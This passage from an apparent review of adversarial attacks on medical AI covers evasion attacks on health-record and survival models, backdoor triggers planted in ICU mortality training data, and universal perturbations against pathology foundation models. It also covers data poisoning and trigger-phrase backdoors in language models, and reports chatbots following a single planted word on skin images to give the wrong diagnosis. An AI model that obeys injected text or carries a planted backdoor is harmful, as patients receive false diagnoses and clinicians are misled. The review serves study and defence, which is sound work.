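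Ye and colleagues also ran LAVA against Retain, and it succeeded on only 10.9% to 12.3% of patients. Watson and Al Moubayed report a much stronger effect for the same attack on the same type of network, with falls of 38 and 29 points. The two groups used different data, and limits on the number of edits may explain part of the gap. MedAttacker, which had no access to gradients, did worse than LAVA on heart failure and kidney disease but better on dementia (14.7% against 11.4%).

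Ye and colleagues suggest that the smaller dementia dataset made the model's gradients inaccurate. Another plausible reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a substitution replaces one code with another. MedAttacker measures the effect of the substitution directly.

### Transformer models of health records

Ye and colleagues recommend transformers as a defence because SAnD resisted the attack very well on heart failure and dementia, but the evidence for this is weak. On kidney disease, SAnD was easier to mislead than Retain. Ye and colleagues also do not report the models' accuracy on unaltered histories. Three quarters of the patients did not have the disease, so a model that nearly always predicted "no disease" could look robust without being useful.

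*MedRep* (2025) describes several newer transformers that learn general patterns from large collections of records before they are adapted to a particular task. BEHRT learned from the records of 1.6 million people and reads a history as a sequence of codes, along with the patient's age at the time. ETHOS predicts how a history will continue, much as a language model predicts the next word. Because these models still take codes as input, an attacker can make the same three kinds of edit. SAnD's mixed results do not show whether these models resist such edits better than it does.

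If many hospitals adapted the same public model, an attacker could also use that model as a substitute for the hospitals' own versions. Shared pretraining often helped attacks on image classifiers transfer, and it might do the same here. Ordinary differences between hospitals may be a more immediate problem, since *MedRep* points out that researchers have not fully explored whether such models perform as well on outside data.

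### SurvAttack and predicted times

*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked survival models, which estimate the time until an event. The event in this study was acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, rather than death. A hospital might use such predictions to decide which patients need attention first.

The data covered 77,809 patients at a university medical centre, with about 66 diagnosis and drug codes each over five visits. While under observation, 16% developed the injury. The others are "censored": researchers know how long each went without the injury but not whether it came later. The c-index therefore counts only pairs of patients in which it is clear who developed the injury first. It is the share of those pairs that the model ranks correctly, much like AUROC.

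SurvAttack can delete, add or replace codes. Like MedAttacker, it sees only the model's outputs. It first scores each possible deletion or addition by

$$h = \Delta F \cdot e^{\lambda\, SI}$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the change in the predicted time, $SI$ is the similarity between the original and altered histories, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity counts. With $\lambda$ at 10, an edit that leaves the similarity at 0.99 scores about 1.5 times as high as an equally effective edit that lowers it to 0.95. The attack makes the highest-scoring edits first, trying a replacement wherever it considers a deletion. It has no fixed limit on the number of edits and stops when the prediction reaches its target or the similarity falls below 0.90. The attack took about 18 seconds per patient on average.

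On a test set of 3,549 patients, the attack reduced the c-index of four survival models from 0.62–0.71 to 0.06–0.08. Random edits reduced the c-index of one of these models, CoxCC, only from 0.71 to 0.64.

The attacker does not need the model's parameters but does need the patients' outcomes. The attack shortens the predicted times of patients who did not develop the injury during observation and lengthens those of patients who did, processing the second group in order of their true times. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues argue that a real attacker might know which patients were more urgent from an early medical assessment or an earlier prediction.

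They liken that situation to a test in which every patient eventually had the event. In that test, the attack was much weaker against two of the four models. CoxCC's c-index fell from 0.55 to 0.46, and DeepSurv's fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Most of the drop in the full test for these two models therefore came from changing how patients with the injury ranked against those without it. Before the attack, both ranked patients within the injured group barely better than chance. The other two models, N-MTLR and DeepHit, ranked the injured patients better before the attack, with c-indexes of 0.62 and 0.65, but both fell to about 0.06, roughly as far as in the full test.

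### Whether a substituted code is a small change

Changing even one diagnosis code can put a false statement into a patient's record, which matters to anyone who reads it, whether or not the hospital uses a model.

Ye and colleagues treat two codes as similar if they belong to the same diagnostic category. In their example, three substitutions lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. One replaced a code for chronic airway obstruction with one for chronic bronchitis, a change a doctor might well overlook. Another changed lower back pain to neck pain. The third replaced alcohol abuse with alcohol dependence in remission, although the next two visits still listed alcohol abuse. Ye and colleagues argue that the category rule keeps the altered history reasonable to a human reader, but they report no review by clinicians.

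Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues noticed that neighbouring codes can contradict each other. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes, for example, are adjacent in ICD-9 but almost never occur in the same patient. The team therefore accepts a neighbouring code only if it appears in more than 75% of the histories that contain the original. This check is sensible for additions but less so for replacements, because two diagnoses that often occur together are not necessarily two names for the same condition.

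Their second test uses a neural network that turns a whole history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the embeddings before and after the attack:

$$SI = \frac{E\cdot E^{*}}{\lVert E\rVert\,\lVert E^{*}\rVert}$$

$E$ and $E^{*}$ are the two embeddings, and $SI$ is 1 when they point in the same direction. The network learned its embeddings by predicting survival, so two histories with a high $SI$ are similar for that task but may not look similar to a doctor. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues also do not report the typical $SI$ between two unrelated patients. If it were 0.85, a threshold of 0.90 would be lax.

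One patient in the study had 44 codes. The attack made eleven edits (five additions, four replacements and two deletions), and the edited history still scored 0.96 for similarity to the original. One edit replaced a barbiturate with a benzodiazepine, which is also a sedative but has different dangers. Across all four models, the most frequently added diagnosis was a heart attack, which appeared in 12.4% of attacks.

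A model that changes its prediction after such an addition may be working properly, as with false laboratory values. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite evidence that a heart attack multiplies the risk of acute kidney injury by 2.6.

Substitutions between near-equivalent codes are better evidence against a model. Two careful coders could describe the same patient's lung disease with different codes, and payment rules may influence which one they choose. If a prediction depends on that choice, the model has a defect that will affect some patients even without an attacker. The success rates of MedAttacker and SurvAttack include both these substitutions and ones that change the medical facts. An attack restricted to codes that trained coders use interchangeably would measure only the first kind, and would probably succeed less often.

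## Backdoors planted in the training data of mortality models

An evasion attacker searches for a change that the finished model is already sensitive to. An attacker who can alter the training data can instead choose the change first and let the model learn to respond to it. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on models that predict death in intensive care. It uses MIMIC-III, the same database as Sun and colleagues' test-time attack.

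The dataset covered 21,139 patients, with 17 measurements for each of the first 48 hours in intensive care. Twelve are continuous, such as temperature and weight. The other five are ordered categories, such as the eye-opening score of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. Each record can hold 816 values, but about 57% are missing, which leaves about 350 in an average record.

### A trigger that resembles ordinary variation

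Backdoor attacks on photographs can use random noise as the trigger. In a health record, noise would make a patient's height rise and fall from hour to hour, which any reader would find odd. Joe and colleagues wanted each measurement in the trigger to vary over time as it normally does.

For each measurement, they calculated a covariance matrix $C_i$, a 48-by-48 table of how closely the values at each pair of hours rise and fall together. They then drew a random series of 48 numbers, $t_i$, that follows the pattern in $C_i$. A patient's height is almost the same at every hour, so the series for height shifts all 48 values by nearly the same amount, while the series for blood pressure can drift up and down.

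The next step sets the size of each series, using the Mahalanobis distance $d$:

$$d(t_i)=\sqrt{t_i^{T}\,C_i^{-1}\,t_i}\qquad\qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i+\frac{2}{d(t_i)}\,t_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the patient's own series. The distance is large when a change departs from the usual pattern, even if the change is small in ordinary units. For example, heart rate measured at two different hours might have a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute at each hour and a correlation of 0.9 between the two values. Raising both values by 5 beats per minute then gives a distance of about 0.5, while raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 gives about 2.2.

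A random series drawn this way has an average distance of 6.89, so scaling it to a distance of 2 shrinks it to about 29% of its original size. If heart rates at a given hour have a standard deviation of 17 beats per minute across patients, the trigger typically shifts them by about 5 beats per minute.

Joe and colleagues added the trigger only to recorded values and left the gaps empty. The victim's software then fills each gap with the most recent value, which carries the trigger forward. This is closer to what an attacker could do than Sun and colleagues' experiment, which altered the data after cleaning. Adding the trigger after the gaps had been filled worked better, but Joe and colleagues call that version hypothetical because the attacker would have to know how the victim fills gaps.

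The researchers drew the series for each measurement separately, so the trigger does not reflect correlations between measurements. For example, it can raise systolic blood pressure while lowering diastolic pressure, although shifts this small would rarely produce an impossible pair of readings. The researchers also tried a single covariance matrix for all 816 values, but the resulting triggers looked less like real data. That matrix has more than 330,000 distinct entries to estimate, compared with 1,176 for the matrix of a single measurement.

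### How the model learns the trigger

To make a model wrongly predict death, the researchers picked survivors at random from the training data, added the trigger to their records and changed their labels to "died". They mixed these poisoned records with the untouched ones and trained the victim models as usual. For the opposite error, they added the trigger to the records of patients who had died and labelled them as survivors.

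Training adjusts the model to fit both kinds of record. The poisoned survivors' records look like those of other survivors except for the trigger, so the model can fit their false labels by treating the trigger as a predictor of death. A logistic regression adds up weighted values, as in the melanoma example, so the trigger adds a roughly fixed amount to the score. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a score of about −2.2. If the trigger adds 6, the score rises to 3.8 and the predicted risk to 98%.

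A model can detect the trigger even though each value moves by only about 0.3 standard deviations, because all the shifts occur together. In an idealised case with complete records and 17 unrelated measurements, the trigger would raise the best weighted sum for detecting it by 2 × √17, or about eight standard deviations. Clean patients would seldom be more than three standard deviations from the average on that sum. Gaps in the records make the trigger less distinct, but the calculation shows why a model can react strongly to it without changing its answers for most clean patients.

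Once the hospital is using the model, the attacker adds the same trigger to the record of any patient they choose. This requires no gradients and no new calculation for each patient, and Joe and colleagues suggest that even a medical device with little computing power could do it. But the backdoor has no effect unless someone adds the trigger to the input at test time. The trigger changes most of the about 350 values in an average record, which is too many to type in at a bedside, so the attacker would need software somewhere between the measurements and the model.

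### Attack success and performance on clean patients

The group used the same poisoned data to attack three models: a logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network in which each layer feeds the next) and an LSTM. The attacker knew nothing about the models. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average.

The attack succeeded more often when the researchers raised either the share of poisoned records, from 1% to 5%, or the strength of the trigger, from a distance of 0.5 to 2. The LSTM was the most resistant model, but the attack's success rate against it also reached 100% with a strong enough trigger and enough poisoned records. Joe and colleagues suspect that the LSTM relies mostly on the last hours of the record, as Sun and colleagues had found, so the earlier part of the trigger has little effect on it.

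The researchers report similar success in causing false alarms and false reassurance. But they tested the trigger for false reassurance on all patients who had died, so deaths that the model misses without any attack also count as successes. Models trained on data in which few patients die often miss many deaths, so ordinary errors may inflate the success rate for false reassurance more than the rate for false alarms.

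Joe and colleagues report that AUROC on clean patients was "more or less the same" with and without poisoning, but they show this in a chart without giving the values. AUROC would also not reveal a general rise in predicted risks caused by the extra "deaths" in the training data.

Those extra deaths are probably the easiest part of the attack to detect. If about 11% of the patients died, as in Sun and colleagues' data, relabelling 5% of all records from survival to death raises the share of deaths to 16%. Relabelling 5% from death to survival lowers it to 6% and changes the labels of nearly half the patients who died. A hospital that compared the training labels with its own register of deaths would notice either change. The researchers based their claim that the poison is hard to detect on plots of the altered measurements and on the clean-patient scores, and did not run any detection software.

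### Evasion, untargeted poisoning and backdoors compared

Untargeted poisoning is the simplest attack on training data. The attacker corrupts records or labels to make the model perform worse in general, without using a trigger or targeting a particular patient.

| | Evasion | Untargeted poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | While the model is in use | Before or during training | Before or during training, and again in use |
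| What they must reach | The input, plus the model, a substitute or the model's outputs | Training records or labels | Training records and usually labels, then the input |
| New calculation for each patient | Usually, except with a universal perturbation or patch | No | No |
| How long the effect lasts | As long as the input stays altered | Until developers retrain or replace the model | The rule can last until developers remove it, but each wrong answer needs the trigger |
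| Whom it harms | Patients whose inputs the attacker alters | Potentially any patient the model assesses | Patients whose inputs contain the trigger |
| Which checks can find it | Comparing inputs with their source, plausibility checks | Tests on trusted clean cases, audits of training data | Audits of training data and labels, searches for triggers, comparing inputs with their source |

The standard way to validate a clinical model is to test it on clean cases, but a backdoor is designed to pass this test. This test works best against untargeted poisoning, because an attack that lowers general performance also lowers the test scores.

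Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe backdoors triggered by patient demographics, such as one that teaches a radiology model to miss tumours in one group. Nobody would have to alter an image to trigger such a backdoor, but the attacker could not choose individual patients. Comparing error rates between groups could reveal the pattern, although staff might mistake it for ordinary bias.

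### Poisoned medical language models

A language model learns from text, much of it from the open web, so false statements in that text can affect its answers without any trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, reports that they planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset.

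The dataset was the Pile, a large collection of text. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the team chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered copies made more false statements about the targeted topics and produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

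The researchers then reduced the share of misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. TechSpot gives no rate for an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of the 7% the attack caused. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm at that level as significant.

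The team estimated that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), would take 40,000 false articles and cost less than $100 to generate. The articles would make up 0.001% of the training data, or 20 million tokens, which is about 500 per article. The estimate covers only the cost of generating the text. An attacker would still have to get the articles into the training data, and the team did not poison LLaMA 2 itself.

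Five standard medical benchmarks failed to distinguish the poisoned models from the controls. Better prompts and further training on instructions did not repair the poisoned models. The researchers therefore proposed checking each answer as the model produces it. Their software picks out medical terms and checks the claims linking them against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations between, for example, drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. NYU Langone does not give a false-alarm rate, which a hospital would need before using the software.

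Testing a model's factual answers may also miss an effect of poisoning on its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained general language models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then had them answer yes-or-no questions in a game where a fixed rule picks the capital from eight cards. In one test, a small model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which poisoning changed the right choice to the false capital. The game is very different from medicine, but a hospital that uses a language model to rank patients would do well to test the rankings as well as the model's factual answers.

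Backdoors in language models may need even less text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest such experiment of its time. Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training text made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German.

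The required number of documents hardly changed with the size of the model or dataset, so a percentage can be a misleading measure of risk. It is less clear how far this applies to mortality models. Joe and colleagues varied the share of poisoned records within one dataset, so the share and the number rose together. Abtahi and colleagues argue that 100 to 500 samples are enough to poison health care AI in general, but much of the evidence they cite comes from laboratory benchmarks of everyday images and general text. It is also easier to train a model to produce gibberish than to recommend a plausible but dangerous dose, and gibberish is easier to notice.

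### Which attack suits which attacker

An outsider who wants one favourable result has little use for a backdoor, because they would have to plant it months before, wait for a hospital to train on the data, and then alter the input anyway. Evasion requires only altering the input. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on health care AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), points out that patients sometimes supply their own data, especially in telemedicine, so they can manipulate it without breaking into anything.

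Outsiders can reach the training data of language models more easily, by publishing false text on the web. NYU Langone describes how an attacker could hide a fake article in a page's invisible code, timed for a known web crawl. The text must then get past the filters that developers apply to crawled pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines this filtering. The attacker can't choose which patients the false text reaches, so this method suits someone who wants to spread a false claim about a drug.

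Abtahi and colleagues imagine a more elaborate attack by outsiders, in which 200 to 500 paid actors visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. Software transcribes the visits into the health record, and later models learn from those records. They estimate that the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000, and they have low confidence in the scenario. The attack would suit a mortality model poorly, because actors can fake symptoms, but a backdoor that causes false alarms needs patients recorded as dead.

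A data supplier is much better placed to poison a model, because it provides both the records and the labels. But to use the backdoor, it needs an accomplice or access to the system where the model runs. A supplier of finished models can also manipulate the training process. In *BadCLM* (2024), which attacked clinical language models that predict death from MIMIC-III records, the attacker controls training and makes some of the network's attention units specialise in detecting the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the backdoored models kept their accuracy on clean samples, and lists public datasets and third-party models as ways to introduce backdoors. A company that both trains a model and runs it on its own servers could plant the backdoor and add the trigger without help.

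An insider's ability to carry out an attack depends more on their job than on their seniority. A clinician can usually change a patient's record and see the resulting prediction, which is enough for some evasion attacks. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, documentation staff and data analysts among those who could insert poisoned samples during routine work. Joe and colleagues' attack requires someone who can change recorded outcomes as well as measurements. A data analyst who prepares the training set and maintains the software that feeds the model might have all the access required.

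These differences in access are one reason a single defence doesn't cover both evasion and backdoors. Adversarial training relies on correct training labels. If the attacker has marked survivors as dead, the method reinforces the false labels along with the true ones. Removing every poisoned record doesn't prevent evasion, because every evasion attack on a mortality model described so far worked on a model trained without poisoned data.

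Software that looks for poisoned training data also misses some of it. On three language models fine-tuned on therapy and diagnosis data, the defence *SCOUT* (2025) cut one backdoor's success rate from 95–100% to 25–44%, while changing accuracy by about two points at most. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two established checks for image data that look for groups of training examples with unusual internal activations. It also notes that ready-to-install tools for health care security teams are scarce.

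Comparing each input with a trusted copy from the original device could catch both an evasion attack and a backdoor trigger, provided the attacker changed the input after the device produced that copy. It would not help against a language model that learned false facts, or against a trigger that occurs naturally in some patients.

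## Attacks on pathology foundation models and on chatbots that read skin images

Each classifier in the 2018 experiments did one job. Two studies from 2026 attacked systems with many uses: networks that prepare tissue images for other diagnostic software, and general chatbots that answer questions about pictures. The researchers had to calculate a change to every pixel to mislead the tissue networks, but could mislead the chatbots with one word.

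### One network behind many diagnostic tools

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. In digital pathology, a scanner turns the glass slide into an image too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small square tiles. A pathology foundation model is a large network that converts each tile into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise what the tile shows. Developers train it on huge collections of slides, mostly without diagnoses, for instance by hiding parts of a tile and having the network predict them.

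Someone who wants to build a diagnostic tool can then leave the foundation model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its features. One tool might detect tumours, another might grade them, and a third might predict whether a breast cancer has oestrogen receptors. If $f(x)$ is the list of features for tile $x$, tool number $k$ can calculate its score as

$$s_k = w_k\cdot f(x) + b_k$$

Each tool has its own weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$, but all the tools use the same features $f(x)$. An attacker who corrupts the features therefore corrupts the input to every tool, without needing to know any tool's weights.

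Many foundation models are free to download, so the attacker may also have an exact copy of the largest part of the product. In the earlier transfer experiments, the attacker had only a substitute network.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, which first appeared in October 2025 as a preprint titled *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. They used seven public models: UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini. All seven are vision transformers, which divide a tile into small squares and use attention to combine information from across the tile.

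### How the universal pattern works

The group calculated one fixed pattern to add to every tile, much as Hirano and colleagues had done for skin images. But instead of aiming at a classifier's answers, they looked for the pattern $p$ that changes the features most:

$$\min_{\lVert p\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x+p)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x+p)\rVert}\right]$$

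The fraction is the cosine similarity between the original and altered features, the same measure that SurvAttack used to compare patient histories. The attacker doesn't need a diagnosis or a classifier, because the formula includes neither.

The researchers ran a form of PGD on 900 tiles of healthy and cancerous tissue, mostly from the bowel, going through them ten times in batches of five. To keep the pattern from depending on one model's peculiarities, they hid a random half of it at each of the 1,800 steps and ignored the part of the gradient that passes through the attention mechanism. Without these precautions, the pattern was stronger against the model used to make it but weaker against the others. The calculation took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Using 100,000 tiles instead of 900 did not significantly improve the results.

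The perturbation budget was 20 of the 255 brightness steps, about four times the budget in the 2018 preprint. Wang and colleagues describe the altered tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they don't report testing this with pathologists.

The table shows the effect of a pattern made using only UNI2-h. KimiaNet and CSCO are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50.

| Network | Images | Accuracy on clean tiles | Accuracy with the pattern |
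|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Nine tissue types | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | Nine tissue types | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Nine tissue types | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| KimiaNet | Lung and colon | 92.8% | 46.9% |
| CSCO | Lung and colon | 83.1% | 20.0% |

Random noise with the same budget hardly affected any of the seven foundation models. The researchers' pattern lowered accuracy by 16 to 52 percentage points on another collection, with six tumour types they had not used to make it.

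With nine tissue types, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so UNI2-h did about as well as chance. The white-box attacks of 2018 reversed the classifiers' answers, but this pattern mostly destroys information, so it is more useful for sabotaging a tool than for getting a particular diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the pattern's appearance. It contains dark spots resembling scattered cell nuclei, which every pathology model has to recognise, and faint grid lines that match the squares into which a transformer divides the tile. The false nuclei might explain the effect on the two convolutional networks, but the grid cannot, because those networks do not divide tiles in that way. This explanation is plausible, but the group did not test the spots and the grid separately. They also tried switching between several foundation models while calculating the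 pattern. As this pool of models grew, the pattern affected models outside it more evenly but harmed each model in it less.

A diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide, and the attack had much less effect at that level. SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides, uses a network called CONCH to process the tiles. The researchers used CONCH to make a new pattern and added it to every tile. SlideChat's accuracy on oestrogen-receptor status fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but its accuracy across all diagnostic tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%.

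Wang and colleagues argue that the damage accumulates over the slide. The figures hardly support that, since SlideChat's overall accuracy fell by five points, compared with 85 points for UNI2-h on single tiles. SlideChat also had less accuracy to lose, so the experiment does not show how well a slide-level tool can tolerate errors on its tiles.

The group warns that the attack could compromise proprietary products, including ones regulated by the FDA, but they tested none. The systems they attacked used the published foundation models unchanged, while a company might retrain the model on its own slides. They also added the pattern at the same position in every tile. An attacker who altered the whole slide image would have to match the way the hospital's software cuts it into tiles, or the pattern would be shifted within them. The article reports no test of a shifted pattern.

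### What the attacker must know about the patient's tissue

Wang and colleagues compared the universal pattern with two more specialised attacks on UNI2-h. The table lists what each requires the attacker to know about the tissue. (The article calls a tile a "patch", so its "patch-specific" attack has nothing to do with adversarial patches.)

| Attack | Knowledge of the tissue | Accuracy on the tiles used to make it | Accuracy on new tiles |
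|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-specific: one perturbation per tile | The exact digital tile and its tissue type | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Class-specific: one perturbation per tissue type | The tissue type | 1.4% | 29.8% |
| Universal: one perturbation for everything | None | 14.1% | 12.3% |

A perturbation fitted to one tile always works on that tile but almost never on others. To alter one patient's slide, an attacker would therefore have to obtain the digital file and repeat the calculation for many tiles. With the universal pattern, they could prepare the attack before the patient arrived.

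Surprisingly, knowing the tissue type did not help on new tiles. The class-specific attack left the classifier with more than twice the accuracy that the universal pattern did. This is probably partly because the class-specific attack targeted the classifier's answer, while the universal pattern targeted the features. In a separate test, a universal pattern that targeted the classifier's answer was also markedly weaker. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the tissue type, because the two attacks also had different targets.

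### Transformers and convolutional networks

Four years earlier, the evidence had seemed to favour transformers as a defence. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer. The two performed about equally well on clean slides from 249 new patients, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.958. White-box PGD with a budget of 0.0015 reduced the ResNet's AUROC to 0.429, but the transformer's only to 0.827. The group recommended that pathology products use transformers for their "inherent protection".

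Their own results at a larger budget are less encouraging. The table shows how many of 450 tiles changed classification under PGD. The second column converts each budget to brightness steps, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Brightness steps out of 255 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 34.7% | 7.3% |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 50.2% | 14.4% |
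| 0.1 | 25.5 | 64.0% | 60.9% |

The transformer's advantage is large at the three smallest budgets and almost gone at 0.1. Wang and colleagues' budget of 20 brightness steps is about 0.078 on this scale, close to the 0.1 in the last row, so the two studies agree where they overlap. The newer study also shows that a single pattern can do similar damage to several transformers.

The tiny budgets also have a practical problem that the article does not discuss. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps, so a change of less than half a step disappears when the attacker saves the file. On the assumed scale, the three budgets at which the transformer did well all fall below that limit, so they matter only if the attacker can alter the numbers inside the running software.

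Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues set aside the budget of 0.1 because they considered it at the limit of what people can see. However, they had measured that limit at 0.13 for attacks on the transformer and 0.19 for attacks on the ResNet. The measurement is weak, since it relied on one doctor looking at three tiles with different amounts of noise.

They also found that the transformer had smaller gradients than the ResNet, so an attacker has to change the image more. This is consistent with the table, but smaller gradients protect a model only when the perturbation budget is very small.

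### Defences for tissue images

Adversarial training helped the ResNet far more than switching to a transformer did. In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' kidney test, it raised the AUROC under the 0.0015 attack from 0.429 to 0.932 and lowered the AUROC on clean slides by 0.006. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) reports that models trained with its method lost about 3% to 4% of their performance under transferred attacks, while models trained by an existing method lost 25% to 30%. Its white-box tests limited changes to 4 and 8 brightness steps, so they do not show whether the method would withstand changes of 20 steps.

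Wang and colleagues tried three other defences. Blurring each tile before analysis removed most of the effect of the standard pattern. They reject blurring because it destroys details that pathologists need, but a hospital could blur only the copy it sends to the model. Their stronger objection is that a new pattern, calculated with the blur included, worked despite it.

They also tested "robustness tokens", small trained additions to a transformer's input that are meant to stabilise its features. The tokens raised UNI2-h's accuracy under attack only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and they lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%.

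The third defence was a small network trained to recognise the perturbation. It caught 99.7% of altered tiles and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On a slide with 10,000 tiles, it would flag about 130 if the slide were clean and nearly all of them if it were altered, so software could easily tell the two apart. The group does not report testing the detector against a pattern calculated to evade it, although they had defeated the blur with that kind of pattern.

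### A single word on a skin image

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. The best-known examples are general chatbots, which people can ask about a photograph of a mole. The model can also read any text in the picture. Prompt injection means planting text in a model's input to change its answer.

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 52 dermoscopy images. Half showed benign moles and half invasive melanomas, all confirmed by laboratory examination of the tissue. The images came from the same international collection as those in the 2018 experiment. In April 2026 the researchers submitted each image through the companies' ordinary web pages and asked for a diagnosis of benign or malignant and eight other details.

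They then planted one word that gave the opposite of the true diagnosis, either as small text in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with the picture), or in both. They ran every version three times. In the table, the accuracies are based on every answer, and the numbers of lesions recognised are based on the majority answer for each image.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Melanomas recognised | Moles recognised | Accuracy with the word in the image | Accuracy with the word in the metadata |
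|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 16 of 26 | 17 of 26 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 4 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 10 of 26 | 20 of 26 | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so these chatbots were poor at the task even without an attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas on clean images. Many of the moles were atypical, which made them hard to classify, but the chatbots still did far worse than specialised skin classifiers.

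The planted word was always wrong, so a model that simply repeated it would have an accuracy of 0%. The last two columns therefore show that the answers matched the planted word at least 98% of the time. The word changed the majority answer on only 30 to 33 of the 52 images, because each model had already been wrong about most of the others.

Güler and colleagues call their test a worst case because the attacker has to know the true diagnosis. An attacker needs that knowledge to make every answer wrong, but could plant a diagnosis of malignancy without knowing what the mole really is.

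Nothing else in the answers would have warned the user. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose, with GPT-5.4's rising from 72 to 82 out of 100 when the word was in both places. Accuracy on seven other details, such as the lesion's size and location, averaged 45.9% before the attack and 44.3% after. The models also gave answers about family history, which can't be determined from a picture of a mole, so a complete and fluent report isn't evidence that the model examined the image carefully.

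Repeating the question would have made matters worse, because the planted word made the answers more consistent and so less likely to prompt doubt. Answers differed across the three runs in 15% to 25% of cases with clean images, but in at most 2% of cases with the planted word.

The metadata result is the hardest to interpret. The researchers could not see which parts of a file each company's web page passes to its model, so they do not claim to know how the word took effect. They describe the runs as independent but do not mention switching off the chatbots' memory of earlier conversations, which could have carried information between runs. The result for visible text is easier to accept because other studies have found similar effects.

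By October 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all announced newer flagship models. The percentages apply to the April 2026 versions, and researchers would need a new test to find out whether the later ones still follow a planted word.

### Earlier tests of planted text in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues reported the effect on older models in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They used images from 18 cancer patients: liver scans by CT, MRI and ultrasound, photographs of melanomas, pictures taken inside the gut, and images of stained tissue. They planted an explicit instruction to report that the organ was healthy, rather than a one-word diagnosis. All the patients had cancer, so the study tested only false reassurance.

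| Model | Lesions missed without planted text | Lesions missed with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

All four models date from 2024 and are long outdated. They followed the planted text less consistently than the 2026 models in Güler and colleagues' test, but this does not show that chatbots have become more vulnerable, because the tests differed. The 2024 models were asked to hide a tumour, which may have triggered their safety training. Güler and colleagues planted a one-word diagnosis, which looks like ordinary information, and made the models choose between two answers, one of which was always the planted word.

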